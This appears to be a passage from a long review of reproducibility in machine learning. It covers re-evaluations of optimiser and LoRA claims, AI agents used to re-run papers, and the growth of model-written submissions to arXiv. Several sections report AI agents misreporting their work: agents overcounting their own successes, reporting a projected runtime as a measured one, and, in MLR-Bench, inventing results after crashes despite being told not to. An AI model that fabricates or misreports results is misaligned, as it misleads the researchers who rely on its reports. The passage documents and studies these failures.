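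In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimisers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They found that several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Changing just the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A claimed twofold speedup over AdamW could therefore come entirely from a badly chosen learning rate for AdamW.

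Optimisers work best with different settings, so using the same ones for all of them would not have solved the problem. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1 (weight decay pulls the model's numbers towards zero). Wen and colleagues instead tuned each optimiser separately, starting from settings close to those its inventors had recommended. They tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error, here on text outside the training data) by more than 0.003. They repeated this for every setting until nothing improved.

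The researchers ran the full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between combinations, and for the largest models they extrapolated the settings from the smaller ones. To check the extrapolation, they also ran the full search for AdamW at the largest size. The extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss found by that search.

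The speedups are savings in data. For each model size, the team fitted AdamW's loss L to the number of training tokens D:

L(D) = α × D^(−B) + β

If a rival optimizer reaches a certain loss after D₁ tokens, the curve gives the number of tokens, D₂, that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D₂/D₁. At a speedup of 1.3, AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match what the rival achieves with 10 billion.

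| Optimiser | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup that Wen and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and some published speedups were exaggerated much more than others. Soap was among the few optimisers that had been compared with a separately tuned AdamW, and its published claim was the most accurate. Muon was far ahead of Soap on the published figures, but the two were close under equal tuning, and Soap overtook Muon when there was a lot of training data. Discounting every published speedup equally would still have left Muon well ahead of Soap.

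Careless tuning doesn't explain every case. The Sophia paper tuned the learning rate of its AdamW baseline, but its software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. Only someone who repeated the comparison with properly shuffled data would have noticed the problem.

In the re-evaluation, Muon and Soap still lowered loss, but by less than first reported. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. A curve fitted to 16 training runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction extrapolates well beyond the model sizes tested, and Kimi K2, a far larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

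Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 re-evaluation by Schmidt and colleagues, which had already concluded that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups claimed for an earlier generation of optimisers. Four years later, fair tuning was still uncommon. This may be partly because, as Pineau and colleagues argue, the field demands less evidence for a new positive result than for overturning an old one. A pretraining corpus therefore probably contains many more claims that some optimiser is twice as fast than corrections of those claims.

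### Disagreement between re-evaluations

Semenov and colleagues published a similar benchmark at about the same time as Wen's team and found that Mars and another optimiser, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's team used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens in the experiments it tuned most thoroughly, while Wen's team used at least 0.4 million. Both rankings may be correct under the conditions each team tested.

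The result can also depend on whether optimisers are compared using equal data or equal training time. Wen and colleagues mostly compared them by the amount of data they needed, because a good implementation can keep the extra computing time of methods like Muon below 10%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) also measured training time, for small models on a single chip with the reference version of Muon. Muon won all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but when training time was equal it led only on images, and AdamW led on language. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time in these tests, so a faster implementation might reverse the language result.

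Researchers also disagree about whether Muon's advantage lasts through *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared models of 1.2 billion parameters pretrained on eight times the usual amount of text. Models that used Muon for both stages scored 33.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while those that used AdamW for both scored 27.8%. The Muon models also did better on three other benchmarks. These results are averages over three random seeds, but only the fine-tuning varied between seeds.

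*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) instead tested how well models learn new material without forgetting the old. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, and it also did better on this test after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining. AdamW did better with more data, up to 38.4 billion tokens. "Muon beats AdamW" is therefore too broad a claim even after careful tuning, and a research model would need to learn the conditions under which each optimizer does better.

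These re-evaluations have influenced some later work. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) proposes two variants of Muon and tests them under the tuned conditions of both Wen's and Semenov's teams. In the tests with Llama models, the variants used the settings already tuned for plain Muon, with at most one setting of their own, which if anything favours the baseline. Under Wen's conditions, both variants still beat Muon at all three model sizes. This result is more credible than a win over a baseline with borrowed settings.

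### Fine-tuning and reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Many papers propose improved variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods, searching extensively over their settings, and concluded that badly chosen learning rates had given "a false sense" of progress. The methods needed different learning rates, and once each had a suitable one, they generally performed about equally well. Plain LoRA often matched or beat the variants, though some variants kept a slight advantage in particular situations.

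The pattern is more mixed for models trained to reason about mathematics. The tests of variation between seeds described earlier, from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, were preparation for a larger comparison. The team tested released models on six benchmarks, using the same hardware and software throughout and the best sampling settings for each model. It ran the three small competition sets ten times and the other benchmarks three times. It also had to retest the models that the new ones were trained from, because a better testing program can raise every score, which would make a published baseline look too low without changing the gain.

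One group of models had been trained from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. In the new tests, the starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, scored 37.0% on the 2024 competition and 30.3% on the 2025 one, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

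The published spreads allow a rough check of these differences. The largest OpenRS lead is 2.6 points with a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance. DeepScaleR's lead is 8.3 points with a standard error of about 2.6. Two other models, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved on the 2024 competition, but their gains didn't carry over significantly to 2025, which suggests that they overfit the older benchmark.

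Reinforcement learning looked much better when it started from a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 64.3% to 79.4%. This was a large and real gain over the starting model, but Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the same model scored higher, at 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero did beat the instruction-trained version of its starting model on five of the six benchmarks.

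The most consistent gains came from fine-tuning on worked solutions written by a stronger model. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME and 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. The researchers tested the models the same way, but the developers had trained them with different data and amounts of compute. The results therefore show which finished models are better, but are weaker evidence about which training method would work best with equal resources.

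*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines some of the more surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that the reward need not be very accurate. It traces conflicting conclusions to how well the model already matched the task before training. Such a claim may be reproducible on its original model and task but not hold in general.

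### How far the results generalise

These cases don't show that most gains in machine learning are illusory, because re-evaluators tend to choose areas that already look suspicious. Unusually large claims that few practitioners had acted on prompted the study of optimisers, inconsistent results prompted the one on reasoning, and poor tuning prompted the one on LoRA. Suppose that 20 of 100 research areas have weak baselines. If researchers re-evaluate the ten most suspicious areas and find weak baselines in eight, the failure rate they observe is 80%, four times the true rate. Publication could make the bias worse, since a re-evaluation that confirms every original result is probably harder to publish.

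Re-evaluators can also make methods look worse than they are. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of electrical brain activity in 30 combinations of model and benchmark. After full fine-tuning, 23 combinations showed a positive average gain, but only five of the gains were larger than twice the standard deviation between seeds. However, the study used the same training schedule for all the models. In a check on 15 combinations, tuning the learning rate separately for each model would have added 0.031 to the gain on average and as much as 0.148, so some of the gains that looked like noise may have been real.

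## What AI agents found when they re-ran papers

Raff's attempts to reproduce 255 papers took years. In the summer of 2026, people using AI coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, in a challenge called ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. (ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is one of the field's main conferences.) Agents make checking possible on this scale, but they also fail for many reasons unrelated to the paper.

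### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised the challenge with the research platform AlphaXiv. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* is the company's account of the results. The 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks, each a public record of an agent's commands, outputs and conclusions on one paper. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) passed in full. At least one claim was rated falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

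For many of the 49% of papers without a verified claim, the result was inconclusive rather than a failure, because files were missing or participants had tested the method only on a small scale.

Each paper had an official list of claims, about five on average, and a script gave every claim its own page in the logbook. (Abid's total of 35,908 claims comes to 5.3 per logbook but 16 per paper, so it probably counts a claim once for each participant who examined it.) The organisers asked the agents, in Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*, to run at least one substantial experiment per empirical claim where feasible. If a paper came without code, the agent still had to try to rebuild the method. It had to label a result "toy" if the experiment was much smaller than the original.

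A language model, GLM-5.2, then judged each claim on the evidence in the logbook. According to the Hugging Face FAQ, a full reproduction or full falsification earned two points, a toy reproduction earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Participants therefore had no incentive to agree with a paper rather than refute it, but they did have an incentive to avoid an inconclusive verdict, even when it was the honest answer.

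The rules also let an agent replace a commercial language model with a similar open one, provided the model was not the paper's contribution. A run with the replacement still counted as a full reproduction. This kept costs down, but a "verified" claim may have been tested on a different model from the one in the paper.

### Why one claim can get two verdicts

After the challenge, someone recounted the leaderboard from its public files in a reply to a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant. ProCreations had 267 "falsified" verdicts. For 142 of them, another participant had earned "verified" on the same claim. Across the challenge, 405 claims from 240 papers received both verdicts.

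One of these was a mathematical corollary about values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint at 60 widths and found that the corollary failed there. Another participant tested four smaller values at three widths, noticed a discrepancy near the endpoint and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge graded each logbook on the evidence it contained, so the first got "falsified" and the second got "verified". The endpoint test was the better experiment, because a general claim is false if it fails at any value it covers, so the two verdicts should not be counted as a tie.

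A verdict of "falsified" does not always involve an experiment. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant rejected all six claims of a paper about reasoning tests within seconds, without running any model, by recalculating figures from the paper's tables. For example, the paper reported one performance drop as 45%, but the recalculation gave 35%. If the arithmetic is right, the paper overclaimed, but the recalculation is not evidence about what a new run would produce.

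Other logbooks contained very little evidence. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, took on a paper about how deception emerges during training, but tested a fully trained model on five mathematics problems. JIghomena expected two "toy" verdicts and no "verified" ones.

The challenge uncovered real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding (filler tokens that make inputs equally long). In another case, counterexamples to a claim appeared only late in a run, so short experiments missed them. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections. But some claimed falsifications were wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organisers withdrew because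 the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units.

### Fixed tests of agents

Participants in the challenge chose their own papers, agents and level of effort, so its percentages can't measure how well agents reproduce papers. Benchmarks can measure this because they fix the task in advance. CORE-Bench, the saturated test of rerunning released code, includes only papers whose code is known to work. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, is much harder. Agents had to replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code, and a language model graded them against detailed rubrics that the papers' authors had helped write.

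Most papers fall somewhere between these extremes. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, therefore let each paper's own release determine the difficulty. They selected 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and divided them into three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 14 of 34 papers (41%) |
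| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model first | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the method from its description | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 of 33 (15%) |

For each paper, the team chose the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the central claim, then set the number to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing limit. For one method of adapting image models, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a single dataset. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced every number an agent reported back to the run that produced it. An agent that copied a number from the paper scored zero.

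The other two agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each of the four tried every paper once, and together they succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so none of the four was among the strongest models available, and their success rates are a poor guide to what the best agents could do.

Lack of computing power doesn't explain most of the failures. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

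The causes of failure are more informative for judging the papers. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, in 38 it measured the wrong released model or file, and in 24 it couldn't get the software to build. The agent caused most of these failures, but for seven papers the released files gave a different setting from the paper.

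In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the tolerance. These failures are the most likely to involve an inflated result, and they make up less than a quarter of the total. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatches came from errors in the paper, errors by the agent, or ordinary variation between seeds and machines, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers.

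The agents were unreliable judges of their own work, and their errors included both overcounting and undercounting successes. They reported 128 successes in total, while the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 where the auditor found 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 where the auditor found 27.

### What a failed attempt implies about the claim

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is real after an agent has tried to reproduce it. The calculation needs three numbers: the share of claims that are real before the attempt (*p*), the share of real claims that agents reproduce (*s*), and the share of false claims that they wrongly confirm (*f*). After a failure, the probability that the claim is real is

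p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The earlier formula for the share of positive findings that are true applies to a success, with *s* as the power and *f* as the false positive rate.

Suppose 70% of claims are real, and agents reproduce 40% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the agents confirm 280 of the 700 real ones and 6 of the 300 false ones, so a confirmed claim has about a 98% chance of being real (280/286). The other 714 attempts fail, but 420 of them are on real claims, so a failure lowers the probability that a claim is real only from 70% to about 59%.

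With agents this weak, labelling every failure a "false claim" would be wrong more often than right. Three independent failures would lower the probability that the claim is true to 35%, but failures are rarely independent, since a missing file stops every agent that needs it.

How strongly a success supports a claim depends mostly on *f*, the share of false claims that agents confirm. If *f* were 20% instead of 2%, the probability that a claim is true after a success would be 82%. An agent that can see the published number might well adjust its experiment until the result matches, so we can't assume *f* is low.

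### Stronger agents

Better agents should make failures more informative, and *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, November 2026) makes it possible to estimate by how much. The researchers drew a random sample of ICML 2026 spotlight papers with code and dropped those that needed too much computing or a closed model, which left 36. They took 1,463 results from the main tables. Five people, with help from coding agents, then separately ran the original code for each result.

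The agents confirmed 70.3% of the results. Another 12.5% ran but gave a number incompatible with the published one, 12.7% could not be run because of missing files or defective code, and 4.4% needed computers or access that the team didn't have. Among the results that ran, 85% matched.

Four agents then tried to reproduce the confirmed results, starting from the released code and with up to 24 hours per paper. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 67.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72.3%, Sonnet 5 on 76.5% and Opus 5 on 89.2%. These rates can serve as *s* in the calculation. With the other two assumptions unchanged, a claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to reproduce would have a 44% chance of being real, and one that Opus 5 failed to reproduce would have a 20% chance. If 85% of claims were real to begin with, as among the results that ran, the chance after a failure by Opus 5 would be 38%.

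Those estimates are probably too favourable to the agents, because people had already made the code work for every result in the test. Some of the remaining failures had little to do with whether the claim was true. One paper's released code labelled all 10,000 validation images as a single class. An agent that used it measured a loss of 8.898, far from the published 2.303. With the labels corrected, it measured 2.288, so the published number was sound.

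Wang and colleagues had another agent repair each paper's code and write down the missing steps, which raised the four success rates to between 90.8% and 94.7%. So most of the weaker agents' failures came from gaps in the released material that they couldn't fill. The study did not measure *f*, because no agent attempted the 183 results that people had failed to match.

Developers can also train agents specifically for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to direct OpenAI's coding agent Codex in recreating figures removed from papers. On tasks from scientific papers held out of training, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time. Its reward depended partly on how closely the new figure resembled the original and how well it supported the paper's claim, which could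 teach an agent to confirm false claims as well as true ones. The grader also scored scientific integrity, and the team found that Faraday avoided shortcuts that would flatter its results. However, they didn't test it on claims known to be false.

A much worse result received more attention. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers") describes a review by SAI, an organisation with a co-founder at the University of Chicago. SAI's system examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 and completed reproduction attempts for 105. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of those papers, and 28 to 30% of the claims in the median paper.

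Leaving out experiments that never ran, stopped early or exceeded the available hardware raises the median to between 42 and 50%, so a good part of the apparent failure came from the checking. SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and over $100,000 each for 17 papers. It did find a clear overclaim in one paper, which described a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, although 6.31% were trained in the released model.

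### Which verdicts could serve as training labels

If developers wanted to use these verdicts to label or weight papers in a pretraining corpus, the most dependable verdict would be a numerical match that a separate auditor has checked. The audit is essential because agents sometimes reach a matching number without measuring it properly. On the released code, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 869 numbers within the tolerance, but Codex, acting as auditor, rejected 173 of them for this reason. In one case that auditing exposed, an agent had measured a duration of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, which it had projected for the full dataset.

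Two people then checked 409 results from eight of the papers by hand. Of the 380 outcomes from released code that Codex had accepted, they judged seven invalid, an error rate of about 2%. Claude missed 13 invalid outcomes in the same set, so the error rate depends on the auditor. Agreement was lower in RECLAIM, where the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines wrong acceptances and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect.) These figures measure how well auditors judged whether an agent really obtained a number, not how often a confirmed claim is false.

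A mismatch between a paper and its code could also make a useful label. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones count as errors. The check didn't measure how many discrepancies the agent missed. Many of those it found were simple omissions from the code, which don't make a paper's claims false.

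Collecting users' complaints takes less work than re-running papers. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that people had reported on the code pages of 1,149 recent papers. These reports could be used to label papers as hard to reproduce, though such papers aren't necessarily wrong.

A person, preferably the paper's author, needs to interpret failed attempts to reproduce results. Dong and colleagues audited 36 conference papers by having authors first state what their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required no action from the authors, since the data may be private, for example, or a full run may take too long. Three of the 48 successful checks required a correction or clarification. The challenge's "falsified" verdicts need the same kind of review, and Salunkhe and colleagues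 note that its organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Tools such as *VERITAS* (2026), which extracts a paper's claims and has coding agents test them, could produce many more verdicts, but each tool's error rate would need to be measured.

A result can be correctly labeled "reproduced" even if the published score is inflated. Wang and colleagues accepted a published score if it was within about three standard deviations of the average of the five human runs, or within 1% of that average, whichever range was wider. Suppose five runs of method A average 83.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The accepted range is then roughly 82.0% to 85.0%, so a published score of 84.5% passes, although it overstates A's average by one point. A mismatch is not necessarily an overclaim either, because published scores that are too low also fail.

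Wang and colleagues also excluded baselines, and the targets in RECLAIM are typically a single score for the new method. A "reproduced" label from either study therefore usually covers the new method's score but not its lead over the baseline. That lead may still come from unequal tuning. The agent would also have to tune and rerun the baseline to label the lead.

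## Papers written with language models and what they add

Language models can help check published papers, but they also help people write new ones. arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement of a new submission limit, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The previous doubling, from 9,869 in September 2016, had taken eight years. Submissions therefore grew by an average of about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and about 40% a year from 2024 to 2026.

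Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold over the same two years, 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Boboris attributes the rise partly to AI tools, which speed up some research tasks. Interest in AI has presumably grown as well, so the increase doesn't show how many papers models wrote.

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year, as Gault (2026) recounts for 404 Media. In October 2025 it stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require first-time submitters to find an established author who would endorse them, a rule that Library Learning Space (2026) describes as an attempt to curb fraudulent submissions. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked model output. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", according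 to CERN Courier (2026). References to papers that don't exist would count, and so would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris calls this a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

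Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the volunteer moderators' time. Some of these are "salami papers", each of which reports only part of a single study. They can distort a training corpus even if every number in them is right, because one experiment looks like several.

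### How researchers estimate the share of model-written text

arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it, but researchers who want to know how many do so usually have to infer it from the text. One method uses word frequencies. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, and in 11% of the same abstracts after a model has rewritten them. If the word occurs in 3% of this year's abstracts, a mixture of 80% human and 20% model text would explain it (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%). The full method uses many words and finds the share α that makes the observed texts most probable:

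α̂ = argmax Σ log[(1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α Q(xᵢ)]

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of the words in text i if a person wrote it, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability if a model did. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) applied a method of this kind to 1.12 million papers and estimated that models had modified up to 22% of computer science text by September 2024, compared with up to 9% in mathematics. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), which includes a version of the study, reports higher estimates for short papers, papers in crowded research areas and papers whose first authors often post preprints.

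The method depends on a sample of model writing, which becomes outdated as models change. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that "delve", the best-known sign of ChatGPT's style, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Newer models may use it less, and authors may have learned to delete it. A word list from 2023 would therefore miss much of the model-written text from 2026.

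A related method measures how far a word's frequency has risen above its earlier trend. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used it to derive lower bounds on the share of abstracts written or edited with language models. The true share may be higher because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words that became more common.

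The alternative is a detector, a classifier trained on examples of human and model writing. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used both approaches in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* to examine the reasoning behind arXiv's rule on reviews. They first tested the approaches on computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT. The word-frequency method wrongly attributed 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers to models, while the commercial detector Pangram flagged none.

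Elazar and Antoniak corrected the word-frequency estimates with a formula from medical screening:

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

Here *f* is the false positive rate and *s* is the share of model-written papers that the method detects. If the method measured 20% in both groups and detected every model-written paper, the corrected share would be 18% for ordinary papers and 8% for reviews. The correction assumes that the false positive rate has stayed the same since 2022, which nobody can check directly because nobody knows which recent papers a model wrote.

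| Estimated share of model-written papers in computer science | Non-reviews, 2023 | Non-reviews, 2025 | Reviews, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in abstracts, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Pangram on abstracts | 2.7% | 23.3% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Pangram on full texts | – | 16% | – | 26% |

Reviews are more likely than other papers to be model-written, but they are a small part of computer science. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that there are almost six times as many model-written papers of other kinds as model-written reviews, so the 2025 rule does not affect most model-written papers. They also found large differences between subfields, with a rate of 9.9% in machine learning and 20.2% in the category on computers and society.

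The full-text figures are lower because some authors apparently use a model mainly for the abstract. Pangram flagged the full text of only 58% of the papers whose abstracts it had flagged. Elazar and Antoniak didn't test the full texts of the other papers, so the figures leave out any paper with a human-written abstract and a model-written body. The figures also leave out submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected.

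### Output and quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors before and after their first paper with signs of model assistance. On arXiv, these authors' output rose by 36.2% relative to that of similar authors whose papers showed no such signs. The estimate excludes the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate it. The data end in June 2024.

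Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the models caused the increase. An author entering a productive period writes more papers, and each paper is another chance to trigger the detector, so higher output could partly explain why the author appears to have started using a model.

Their result on quality is more relevant to machine learning. They measured each text's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and used later publication as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of model use, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. The pattern was the same for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, with reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. These comparisons are within each group, so they don't show that model-assisted papers are worse on average. But a reader, or a program that selects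 training data, can no longer treat complex prose as a sign of careful work.

Bekkerman and colleagues are less alarmed. They analysed the full texts of 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published from 2015 to 2025, and found that most earlier trends continued after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent and 199 significantly less frequent. Papers kept adding technical terms, tables and figures at about the same pace as before.

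These measures cover vocabulary, structure, topics and collaboration, but not whether results are true. A paper with an invented experiment can have the usual sections and a normal number of tables. Some of the word changes may matter for overclaiming. "Establish" and "confirm" were among the words that rose most in frequency, and "show" was among those that fell most. In RIGOURATE, claims that went further beyond their evidence contained slightly fewer words like "show". This is only a hint, since neither study tested whether model-assisted papers overclaim more than others.

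### From polished prose to invented results

Many of the papers that detectors flag probably contain ordinary human research. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that the language had changed more in those by scholars working in non-English-speaking settings. They argue that models help these scholars meet the demands of publishing in English. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise found a larger rise in arXiv output for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0%) than for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (23.7%). A model that only polishes a paper's English does not change the experiments or the numbers, and the most harm it is likely to do is strengthen a cautious sentence. The shares in the table are therefore not estimates of how much of the literature is unreliable.

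An agent that runs the experiments and writes the paper without supervision can do much more harm. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine learning conference workshops for *MLR-Bench*. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from simulated or placeholder data.

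The agent's logs show that when a program crashed or software was missing, the agent often made up plausible results and carried on, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. A human reviewer noticed one case because the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

The problem was hard to see from the writing. Three different models supplied the ideas and wrote the papers, while Claude Code ran the experiments. Average scores were between 7.4 and 7.8 out of 10 for clarity, but only between 3.3 and 4.1 for soundness. Each paper cost between $1.15 and $2.40 to produce.

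Chen and colleagues report an 80% rate of fabricated or invalid results, but this is based on ten tasks that they selected by hand. Even if the tasks were a random sample, so few would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that write whole papers. They reduced eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 to short specifications and gave all eight to each system. Three of the 48 attempts failed, leaving 45 manuscripts. Eight of these were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37.

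Three researchers with machine learning experience then reviewed each of the ten papers. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations and judged that none of the systems reliably produced papers ready for publication. The overall ratings of the human and automated reviewers correlated only weakly (0.29), although ten papers are too few to measure a correlation well. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

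The 59% figure could be too low in one respect. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes text but runs no experiments, so no experiment supports any new result in its manuscripts. Yet the reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems whose papers they evaluated. They had no runs to inspect, and its invented results may have been more plausible.

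These rates should not be applied to agents from late 2026, because both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. The systems in MLReplicate ran mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini. A better agent gets stuck less often, so it has fewer occasions to invent a result. But the newer agents in RECLAIM, taken together, still claimed far more successes than they had achieved.

*Paper mills* are businesses that produce papers, often with invented or recycled results, and sell places on the author list. A manuscript from CycleResearcher cost $0.46, so with such systems the cost of writing no longer limits how many papers a mill can offer. Requiring an endorsement makes it harder for a mill to submit through new accounts, but an established author can still submit a bought paper.

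A person who checks an agent's experiments can prevent much of this, but only by looking beyond the manuscript. In MLR-Bench, an automated judge with access to the code and logs found more fabrication than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers. Like those reviewers, a researcher who only edits an agent's draft can miss what the logs show, such as whether a run crashed, how many seeds the agent tried and whether it tuned the baseline. When a person checks the work, agents could even reduce overclaiming, because they make it less tedious to repeat an experiment or tune the baseline properly.

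### Why a proof is easier to check than a method claim

Critics of arXiv's limit argue that it targets the wrong thing. Avasthi (2026) writes that AI-assisted work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi also objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time. arXiv partly agrees, since its policy allows AI-assisted papers that meet its scholarly standards. It limits the number of papers because moderators can't assess quality fast enough.

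In mathematics, quality can be a workable test of a paper even when a model does all the writing. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with proofs in code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, whether a person or a model wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

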